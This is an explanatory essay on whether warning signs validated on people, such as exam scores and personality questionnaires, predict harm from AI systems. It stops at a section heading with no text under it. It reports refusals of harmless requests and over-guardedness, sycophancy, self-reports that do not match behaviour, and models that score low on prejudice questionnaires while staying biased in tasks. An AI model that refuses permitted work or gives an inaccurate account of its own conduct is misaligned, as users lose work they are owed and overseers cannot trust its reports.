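# Warning signs validated on people, and how well they predict harm from AI systems

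## What makes a warning sign predictive, and what can break in a new population

A warning sign, or proxy, is something easy to observe that people use to predict a harm that is rare, late or hard to observe. Examples include speeding tickets, failed licensing exams and troubling answers on personality questionnaires. Insurers, licensing boards and employers trust such signs because studies of people have linked them to what happened later.

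Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many of the same signs. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write new text, answer professional exams and questionnaires. Driverless cars break traffic rules. *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (Fauss, 2025) describes users and researchers who compare language models by their scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. The practical question is whether a sign validated on people can also be trusted when it comes from an AI system.

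A sign's criterion is the outcome it should predict, such as injury crashes or harm to patients. Its predictive validity is how well it forecasts that outcome in a given population, so a test may have predictive validity among college applicants but not among pilots. A sign gives false reassurance when it looks good but harm follows, and a false alarm when it looks bad but no harm follows. False reassurance lets a dangerous system into use, while a false alarm keeps a useful one out or sends engineers looking for the wrong fault.

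The SAT shows how much a sign depends on its criterion, the outcome it is meant to predict. Among students, scores correlate well with several measures of academic success. A language model can also score very well, but as Fauss points out, it will not enroll in college, so it has no academic success for the score to predict. Anyone who wants to use the score for a model has to name another outcome, such as the quality of the model's work for a company's customers, and show that the score predicts it.

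### From a trait to a score

Many signs do not cause the harm they predict. A ticket for rolling through a stop sign does not bring about next year's crash; both come, for the most part, from the way that person drives. Psychologists call the hidden thing behind a score a latent trait, and they write its relation to the score as an equation:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

Suppose carelessness is measured on a scale where the average driver is at zero, and the score is the number of violations in five years. An intercept of 1 means that the average driver gets one violation, and a loading of 2 means that each one-point increase in carelessness adds two more. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as happening to drive past a police patrol. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) writes this equation for each question in a test and adds up the question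 scores to get the total score.

A test has measurement invariance across two populations if it relates to the trait it measures in the same way in both. Researchers usually check this by adding restrictions to a statistical model in steps and seeing whether the model still fits the data after each one.

The first requirement is configural invariance, which means that the same questions must group together under the same traits in both populations. *Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* gives the word "fussy" as an example of how this can fail. "Fussy" means picky in British English and easily upset in American English, so a question that uses it would probably measure different traits in the two countries.

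Metric invariance also requires the loadings to match across groups, so that a one-unit increase in the trait changes the score by the same amount in each group. A count of traffic violations would fail this requirement if it rose steeply with carelessness in one town but barely rose in another that had no traffic police.

Scalar invariance also requires the intercepts to match. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* gives the example of a maths word problem. Girls are on average better readers than boys, so a girl may find the problem easier than a boy of equal mathematical ability. The problem still measures mathematical ability in both groups, but girls' better reading slightly raises their scores on it, so the intercepts differ. Some psychometricians also ask for strict invariance, which requires the amount of error to be equal.

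All of these steps assume that there is a trait to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies to language models an older causal account of validity, under which a measure is valid only if the thing being measured has the attribute and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A model can agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but anxiety in a person requires a persisting self and a body that threats can hurt, and nobody has established that current models have either. Lin writes that "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean." Researchers have begun to check the structure of language models' questionnaire answers directly, but no such check exists for most of the signs that people now look for in AI systems.

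### From a score to an outcome

Someone who sets an insurance premium can do without the trait. What matters to an insurer is the outcome, and for that a simpler equation will serve:

outcome = a + b × score

Here *a* is the expected outcome at a score of zero, and *b* is the change in the expected outcome with each extra point. Predictive invariance means that the same score predicts the same outcome in two populations, so one *a* and one *b* fit both.

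Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, derive the slope *b* for a test score used to predict later performance. It equals the effect of the true trait on the outcome, multiplied by the reliability of the test (the share of the variation in scores that reflects the trait and not error), plus a term for omitted variables. Omitted variables affect the outcome and tend to vary with the trait, but are not in the equation. For college grades, they include the opportunity to learn, academic advice and the difficulty of the courses.

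A sign may predict outcomes among people partly because it tends to occur with other things that affect those outcomes. A person with a high exam score has usually also spent years in classrooms, met deadlines and had teachers correct their mistakes, and these experiences contribute to some of the good outcomes that follow. A language model with the same score may have had none of them. The slope relating scores to outcomes would then be different for models, even if the score measured knowledge equally well in both groups.

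Prediction equations differ between groups of people, too. Aguinis and Culpepper reexamined College Board records of first-year students at 176 US colleges and universities. They compared about 30,000 Black students with 304,000 White students in 247 groups of entrants, and about 36,000 Latinx students with 309,000 White students in 264. In every group of entrants, the best-fitting model had different slopes and different intercepts for the two populations. Researchers dispute how much this matters. Dahlke and Sackett, working partly from the same records, concluded that the differences are small and that the tests mostly overpredict the performance of underrepresented students. Either way, a single equation does not quite fit both populations, even though they are the same species, at the same colleges, with the same criterion.

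### Why the two kinds of invariance conflict

A test that measures a trait the same way in two populations (measurement invariance) will generally not predict outcomes the same way in both (predictive invariance). The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in papers from 1995 onwards that when the populations differ in the trait, the two kinds of invariance can hold together only under narrow conditions. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) restates the result for populations with different average levels of the trait. A test that is unbiased as a measure will generally need a different prediction equation for each population, and if one equation fits both, the test must be biased as a measure.

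The reason is error. A score is a noisy reading, so the best guess about a person's trait lies somewhere between what the score suggests and what is typical of the population that the person comes from. In Sočan's derivation, for a test that satisfies scalar invariance, the guess works out as follows:

expected trait = (1 − reliability) × population average + reliability × trait level suggested by the score alone

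Two people can get the same score on a test that treats them alike and still differ in their expected traits, if they come from populations with different averages. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8 and both scores suggest a trait one standard deviation above the average of population A. If the first person belongs to A, whose average is zero, the best guess for their trait is 0.8. If the second belongs to population B, whose average is 0.5, the best guess is 0.1 + 0.8, or 0.9. Their expected outcomes differ as well. The usual explanation of measurement invariance, that equal scores mean equal amounts of the trait, is therefore only approximately right. A test designer could force the predictions to agree, but *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) notes that one way to do that is to add questions biased against the lower-scoring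 group.

Among people, the discrepancy is often too small to matter. Sočan tried reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 and population averages up to half a standard deviation apart. When the test was equally reliable in both populations, the gap never exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, which he tentatively treats as negligible. But the gap grows as the averages move further apart. At a reliability of 0.8, two populations whose averages were three standard deviations apart would differ by 0.6 standard deviations at the same score. Nobody knows how far a population of AI systems is from a human one on most traits of interest, or whether that distance has any meaning.

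Measurement invariance and prediction invariance can also both fail at once. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, examined the two together on SAT data, which researchers rarely do even for people. They rejected measurement invariance for the mathematics section in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same standing on the underlying trait. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in prediction intercepts were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for error in the test scores.

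For this reason, we can't infer that the human forecast applies to an AI model just because the test works the same way on it. Nor can we infer that a model has the human trait because its scores and outcomes happen to fit the relationship found in people. Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that observed scores and outcomes alone are not, in general, enough to determine whether a test is biased.

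For comparing groups of people, Borsboom and colleagues prefer measurement invariance, partly because the choice of criterion, and of when to measure it, is largely arbitrary. This objection is much weaker for a warning sign, because the harm people want to avoid supplies the criterion. If the sign reliably predicts a piece of software's crashes, a regulator doesn't need to know what carelessness would mean in software. But this requires an *a* and a *b* estimated from the outcomes of AI systems. People turn to warning signs when such outcomes are scarce, which is why they borrow the equation estimated on humans.

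### What researchers have checked on AI benchmarks

The most common warning sign for AI systems is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare them. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems is treated as able to reason mathematically. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score reflects the capability it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adds that researchers usually validate a new benchmark by comparing it with an older one, which may itself be invalid.

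Zhu shows that for AI systems, too, the structure of test scores can be a poor guide to what predicts best. He analyzed a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. In the 96 configurations with complete scores, those four did not form a separate group. A single general factor dominated the scores, and newer models tended to score higher on it. Yet several factors predicted a held-out professional benchmark slightly better than one general index did. That advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The analysis predicted only other benchmark scores and included no one's actual work, so it falls some way short of the predictive validity that matters for harm.

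*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer. It tests whether models that do well on common-sense questions also do well on later tasks that need the same skill, and whether the scores add anything to what a model's size and its results on unrelated tests already predict. Two of the benchmarks, False Beliefs and TRIP, most consistently improved predictions for model families not used to fit the prediction, so some signs do forecast performance in AI systems. Older benchmarks whose makers had revised them to remove flaws mostly ranked the models as before and did not predict much better, so fixing flawed questions is apparently not what makes a benchmark predictive.

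### An invented example: the careless driver

This example uses invented figures, rather than the real evidence on violations and crashes, to show the mechanism. One driver in ten is careless. In a given year, a careless driver has a 50% chance of breaking a certain traffic rule and a 4% chance of crashing. For a careful driver, the chances are 10% and 1%. Breaking the rule does not itself cause crashes, so within each group, drivers who break it crash no more often than those who do not.

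Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers are careless, with a 4% crash risk, and the other 900 are careful, with a 1% risk. Fifty careless drivers and 90 careful ones break the rule. These 140 drivers have 50 × 0.04 + 90 × 0.01 = 2.9 expected crashes, or a risk of about 2.1% each. The other 860, 50 careless and 810 careful, have 50 × 0.04 + 810 × 0.01 = 10.1 expected crashes, or about 1.2% each. The violation is useful enough for an insurer to charge for it, but it is a weak sign because most rule-breakers don't crash and most crashes involve drivers with a clean record.

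In a town where only one driver in a hundred is careless and every other number is the same, the sign measures carelessness exactly as before, because careless drivers still break the rule half the time and careful ones a tenth of the time. But nearly all the rule-breakers are now careful drivers, so the rule-breakers' crash risk falls to about 1.1%, against 1.0% for everyone else. This is an example of Millsap's conflict, since the sign predicts crashes differently even though it measures carelessness the same way. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, prove a general version for any pass-or-fail test that people with more of the trait are more likely to pass, under mild assumptions about how the trait is distributed. When two populations have different averages and the same spread, a pass is better evidence of the trait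 in the population with the higher average, and a fail is better evidence of its absence in the population with the lower average.

Suppose instead that 1,000 driverless cars run the same software, and that a gap in the software makes them break the rule at one unusual type of junction. The routes of 300 cars happen to cross such a junction. The gap doesn't affect the risk of a crash, which is 0.5% for every car.

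| Population of 1,000 | Number that break the rule | Crash risk of rule-breakers | Crash risk of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, one in ten careless | 140 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Drivers, one in a hundred careless | 104 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Driverless fleet with one software gap | 300 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the fleet, cars with a violation are no more or less likely to crash than cars without one. Someone who applied the figures for the first group of drivers would raise a false alarm, expecting about six crashes among the 300 offending cars when the true expectation is 1.5. If every car had a crash risk of 5% instead, the violation would still not predict crashes, but the same person would underestimate the risk, expecting about eight crashes among the 700 cars with clean records when the true expectation is 35.

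Sočan's formula gives the same result. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from variation in the trait. Copies of one program do not vary in the trait, so the sign's reliability within the fleet is zero, and the best guess about any car is the fleet's average, whatever that car did at the junction.

The example assumes that breaking the rule is harmless in itself. If the gap had made cars run red lights, the violation would endanger people directly, and the link between violation and harm would hold for machines as well as people without any shared trait. The violation might also be evidence about the company that left the gap open, since a company that overlooks one thing may overlook others, but testing that claim would require records from many companies.

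### Where the link can break

In an AI system, the link between a warning sign and the outcome it is meant to predict can fail at one or more of five points.

1. The common cause is missing. In people a trait such as carelessness produces both the sign and the harm, and the system may contain nothing that plays this part.
2. The system reaches the sign by another route. Lin gives the case of questionnaire items that appear word for word in a model's training text, so that the model can answer from memorized associations and without the trait that the items should detect.
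3. The developer optimized the system for the sign. Training toward a good score can raise the score and leave the outcome where it was, which turns a good score into false reassurance.
4. All copies share one fault. A thousand drivers make a thousand more or less separate sets of mistakes, but a thousand copies of a program can repeat a single mistake, so a large count may amount to one piece of evidence.
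5. The setting of use differs from the test. An exam question arrives with all the facts needed to answer it, whereas a person who asks for help may leave out the fact that matters most.

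## Personality and attitude questionnaires given to language models

People answering a personality questionnaire rate how far they agree with statements such as "I worry about things", usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The best-known questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Attitude questionnaires use the same format to measure views, such as those about women or Black Americans. Researchers now give both kinds to language models, hoping that a few hundred answers will warn of behavior that would be slow or expensive to observe.

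Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviors only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) in which such traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior at more than about 0.20. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so 0.20 means about 4%. Questions about what someone intends to do in a particular situation predict behavior better, with a correlation of about 0.47, or 22% of variation.

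Researchers have also used questionnaires for their most direct tests of measurement invariance between people and AI systems, which means that a test relates to a trait in the same way in both.

### How factor analysis compares people with models

The first step in factor analysis is to calculate how strongly many respondents' answers to each pair of statements correlate. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", and neither answer reveals much about how inventive they are. The analyst then looks for a small number of hidden factors that would produce this pattern. Each statement gets a loading on every factor, which is how much the answer changes when the factor changes. People's answers to a Big Five questionnaire yield five factors, and each statement loads mainly on one of them. The analyst then repeats the calculation on language models' answers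 and compares the loadings with those from people.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) examine the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure only open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness is 0.60 and its other loadings are all below 0.30, the paper's cut-off. The researchers then gave the whole 60-statement questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4 a hundred times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. For GPT-4, the statement's loading was 0.25 on open-mindedness and 0.24 on neuroticism. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to this statement but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers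 had to leave them out of the analysis.

The comparison is not exact, because the human factors describe differences between 470 people, whereas GPT-4's hundred runs differ only by chance. One person who filled in the same form a hundred times might not produce the five factors either. Researchers can also create a population by telling one model to play many characters, though the result may depend on the characters they choose, or by testing many models, though most available models descend from a small number of originals. The case against invariance is fairly strong mainly because the human structure has failed to appear under all three approaches.

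### Agreeing with opposite statements

In two 2023 papers, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* and *Challenging the validity of personality tests for large language models*, Dorner, Sühr and colleagues reported that models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. When the researchers told a model to play different characters to create variation, its answers did not separate into the five personality factors found in people. In 2024, Peereboom and colleagues ran factor analyses of several personality questionnaires. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports that these analyses produced arbitrary factors that did not match those in human data.

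Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how the first problem could produce the second. They split each answer into parts:

answer = midpoint + direction × (trait − midpoint) + bias + error

A statement's direction is +1 if it expresses the trait and −1 if it expresses the opposite. The bias is a respondent's tendency to pick high or low numbers regardless of the statement. Suppose a person answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between the answers is 1, so the person's neuroticism is 1 above the midpoint, or 4. The answers average 3, so the bias is zero. A model that answers 4 to both statements has a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 1.

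Suppose each respondent gets one average score for the statements that express a trait and another for the statements that express its opposite. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on one set will score low on the other, and the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, meaning a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the statement says, the correlation will be positive. Meyer and colleagues compared 20,993 people with 56 models on a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire. The correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models chose the same number for every statement, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

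More capable models were somewhat less biased. Among the 46 open-source models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), bias fell only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person. Ten is a small sample, and the result may not hold for the best models released since.

A model with a response bias can get normal scores on a personality questionnaire. Questionnaires reverse the scoring of statements that describe the opposite of a trait, so if half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores at the midpoint of every trait. Human averages are also near the midpoint, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite. If few statements were reversed, the same model would appear to have a strong trait. Meyer and colleagues found that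 they could produce a profile by choosing which statements to include. They saw the same potential problem in gambling tasks, where a model that prefers the option labelled "B" will seem to like risk if B is always the risky option.

### What differs between one model and another

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They had first checked the content of five such questionnaires and found that the original human wording did not suit language models, but that adapted wording could. Even so, differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores, which is too little for the questionnaire to rank them. The models resemble the fleet of identical cars in the invented example, where the best guess about any one car was the fleet's average. Four of the five traits also merged into one,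 with correlations of 0.92 or more. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues also compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that this training moved scores toward socially desirable traits.

The dimensions that distinguish people may not apply to models in the same way, according to *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). The paper cites earlier work in which a model's scores shifted substantially with the wording of the prompt or with further training, which casts doubt on whether the questionnaires measure anything stable in models.

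Exams raise the same difficulty, because people and chatbots can get similar totals by succeeding on different questions. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared how 931 high school students and six chatbots did on a 22-question chemistry test, which each chatbot took 20 times. Overall success rates were similar, but on one question 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbot attempts were correct, and on another 43% and 92% were. The study's method checks whether one group is more likely to get a particular question right when respondents did equally well on the rest of the test. One version of the method flagged ten of the 22 questions as working differently for chatbots, before the researchers screened out false positives. A chatbot's total is therefore a poor guide to which parts of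 chemistry it will get wrong.

### Structure that does carry over

Models' answers show some of the structure found in human answers. Jung and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models when the prompts included descriptions of characters to play. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined models as stand-ins for survey respondents. It measured how closely their loadings matched human ones with a congruence coefficient, on which 1 means an identical pattern. On a questionnaire about work performance, average congruence was 0.83, against a chance level of 0.37, and congruence was above chance for all 30 models for which the analysis reached a solution.

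Average congruence for work engagement was even higher, at 0.86, but chance alone gives 0.76 because that questionnaire's structure makes high matches likely by accident. Ten of 37 models scored no higher than that chance level. On all four questionnaires in the study, a single general factor also explained more of the shared variation in the models' answers than it does in people's.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* suggests where the structure in models' questionnaire answers comes from. It gave 14 models the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others. The predicted answers showed the same pattern of correlations between scales as people's real answers, but the correlations were stronger. The study also found a matching pattern in the internal activity of the larger instruction-trained models.

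Models have learned how human answers go together, which helps anyone who wants to simulate a survey. But a model can predict how anxious people answer without being anxious itself, just as an actor can fill in a questionnaire for a character. A safety assessor wants to know about the model's own tendencies, and accurate predictions about 272 people are little help with that.

Changing the format may help more. Lin describes one method that infers values from a model's free writing instead of numerical ratings. The profiles largely reproduced the circular arrangement of values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, where neighboring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. With another method, which added concrete scenarios to abstract statements, traits were related in sensible ways. For example, agreeableness had a strong negative relation to the "Dark Triad" of narcissism,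 Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

### Whether the answers predict behavior

For a warning sign, a tidy structure matters less than a link to what the system does. Jung and colleagues looked for that link in 17 models, using three established questionnaires and a realistic task for each:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words associated with gender stereotypes.
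- For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users with otherwise identical profiles, and the researchers compared how well-off the neighborhoods were.
- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance, and another model judged which moral values the advice affirmed.

The questionnaires were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed far more answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale after the reversal, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale.

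The scores also correlated with one another much as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). If each model counts once, correlations of this size among 17 models fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so they are only suggestive. Even so, these results on their own might have led a researcher to conclude that the tests worked.

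The questionnaires did not predict the models' behavior. Correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior on related tasks were weakly positive at best, and they were negative for sexism and racism. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote reference letters for women full of phrases about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a management job. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

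Jung and colleagues suggest that openly prejudiced statements trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. If so, developers have in effect trained models to get low scores on the questionnaires without reducing bias in the tasks they perform, and a low score is falsely reassuring. The study used only one task per trait, and counting words is a rough way to measure sexism. But someone who used these questionnaires to choose the least biased model would have done no better than chance, and perhaps worse.

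### The argument for giving up human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude from findings like these that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build new ones. They compare current practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. In their view, human tests fail on models for two reasons. Psychologists calibrated the tests on people, so the factor loadings, which relate each question to a trait, may not apply to a model. The traits also summarize how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another, which may not be a useful way to describe software. Until someone shows that a test measures the same thing in models as in people, they argue, reading a model's score as a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the model is.

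They also argue that publicity about models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and they point to three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

The argument about what the scores mean is persuasive. If most of the difference between two models' neuroticism scores comes from a tendency to choose high numbers, the scores don't justify calling one of them more neurotic. The heart rate analogy is weaker because it assumes that language models lack a personality, just as robots are known to lack a pulse. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that assumption about language models.

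The argument is weaker on prediction. Sühr and colleagues claim that different loadings undermine a test's ability to predict what a model will do, but their worked example includes no data on behavior. The claim also doesn't follow from the statistics, since a score can predict an outcome without measuring the trait it was named after. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition benchmarks, models' accuracy changed but their ranking held, and Sühr and colleagues accept that such rankings are useful even if the scores measure nothing deeper. By the same reasoning, a human questionnaire would be worth keeping if it ranked models correctly by how they behave. The evidence that the questionnaires on sexism and racism rank models badly is a better reason to distrust them.

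The paper leaves open basic questions about what should replace human tests, including whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, what a representative sample of models would be, and which traits are worth measuring in a machine.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, developed a questionnaire specifically for language models. He wrote 300 items about things that language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering the user or adding unrequested disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models from 17 developers 30 times and derived five factors from the answers. The factors were excellent by the usual internal standards. Answers to items within a factor agreed closely, and the same five factors appeared when he analyzed the two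 halves of the data separately.

He then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to everyday requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the five factors, and three AI models rated all of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high score describes | Self-report with human ratings | AI judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
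| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses unclear requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain this low correlation, because ratings this reliable would have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness, the most telling trait for safety, had the most reliable human ratings of the five, but models' self-reports were almost unrelated to those ratings. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.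 Verbosity showed a stronger correlation, but with only 25 models this could be due to chance, and models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably longer answers.

Contreras found that the gap between models' self-reports and their behavior remained after removing borrowed human concepts from the questionnaire. Those concepts alone therefore don't explain the gap, and writing new items is not enough to close it. Contreras suggests that training shapes how a model describes itself without making its behavior match.

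Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought that this part of it worked. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive, given the small number of models.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues found conditions under which a model's answers predict its behavior. They asked 11 models about specific behaviors, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. Each model then did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to be consistent. They repeated this under 54 combinations of settings for each model and checked whether the answers and the behavior changed together.

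The average correlation was 0.67 for a model's honesty about its own confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy (here, giving in to other people's wrong answers), and 0.22 for risk-taking in the card game. The three together averaged 0.40, which is within the range found in human studies of intentions. The correlations for Big Five questions asked under the same conditions were only 0.06 to 0.07.

This is compatible with Contreras's finding, because Contreras compared 25 models on how cautious and wordy they were, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a single model's answers and actions shift together. The correlation also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a prediction equation estimated on one model could be badly wrong for another. On a fourth task, a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. Models that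 reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal, but an assessor who trusted the stated intention would be falsely reassured.

Much of the agreement between the questionnaire answers and behavior came from testing both in the same conversation. A model that has just answered questions about a policy tends to adopt it, because its answers are still in the context. When the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, as they would be in deployment, the link remained for implicit bias and honesty but broke down for sycophancy. The models' implicit bias was almost the same across conversations, their honesty was partly consistent, and their sycophancy was not consistent at all. They therefore had no steady tendency toward sycophancy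 that a questionnaire could have predicted.

Giving a model a detailed character to play made its questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations, but its behavior didn't match those answers any better. A company that gives its assistant a fixed persona may therefore get very consistent answers about how careful the assistant is but learn little about how careful it will be with customers.

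## Medical exam scores and advice given to patients

A language model that misjudges its own character can still earn an accurate exam score, because exams test for right answers and don't rely on the model's description of itself, as questionnaires do. Among people, exams also have a better record than questionnaires of predicting harm. To practise in the United States, a doctor must earn a medical degree, train under supervision and pass the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Language models now correctly answer more than 90% of questions in the style of this exam. Their scores should help to predict bad medical advice, such as telling someone with bleeding in the brain to lie down and rest.

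### Doctors' scores and their patients' deaths

In 2014 Norcini and colleagues studied doctors who had moved to the United States after medical school abroad. Those with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates among their patients a decade later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* describes this as the only study at the time to relate exam results to patient outcomes. The same paper found that UK doctors who did badly in two postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions from their regulator.

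The best estimates of the effect's size come from Pennsylvania. A later study by Norcini and colleagues of 196,881 hospital stays there found that the odds of a patient dying in hospital were 5.51% lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's average USMLE score. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed these records with a method that accounts for patients sharing doctors and doctors sharing hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or strokes, under 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. After adjusting for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses, the odds of death were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%.

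About 27 in every 1,000 patients in the sample died, so a 6% reduction in the odds means roughly 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000. That matters across a whole health system but is little help in judging any one doctor. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals, and adding exam scores to the model barely changed the estimated variation between doctors. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates. The model associates the same reduction with an exam score three standard deviations higher. The researchers worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the exam's data and has an interest in showing that the exam works, although the modest size of the result makes it easier to believe.

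Exam scores predict other exam scores better than they predict work with patients. In the studies that *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reviews, USMLE scores explained 17–27% of the variation in trainees' results on a later written exam in internal medicine. Another study found no link with supervisors' ratings of first-year trainees. A third had 34 trainees examine people playing patients and found correlations of only 0.20 and 0.09, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest link.

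Even if the Pennsylvania equation applied exactly to language models, a model that scored two standard deviations above the average doctor would have only about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the predicted safety comes from the equation's baseline, in which 973 of every 1,000 patients survived under the care of doctors who could examine them, order tests and call on nurses and colleagues. A chatbot that advises someone at home has a different baseline, which the exam does not measure.

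### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people ask a model for medical help. They ran a preregistered randomized trial with 1,298 participants. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly tired and out of breath. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance.

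The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all released in 2024.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone gave the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People with a language model did no better than the control group on either measure.

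The 56.3% is as important as the larger drop. Even with all the facts and no confused user, models that could nearly always name the illness chose the wrong course of action more than four times in ten. Exam questions mostly test diagnosis, but the choice of action matters more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital tonight, and it was what the models did worst in this trial.

### Where the information was lost

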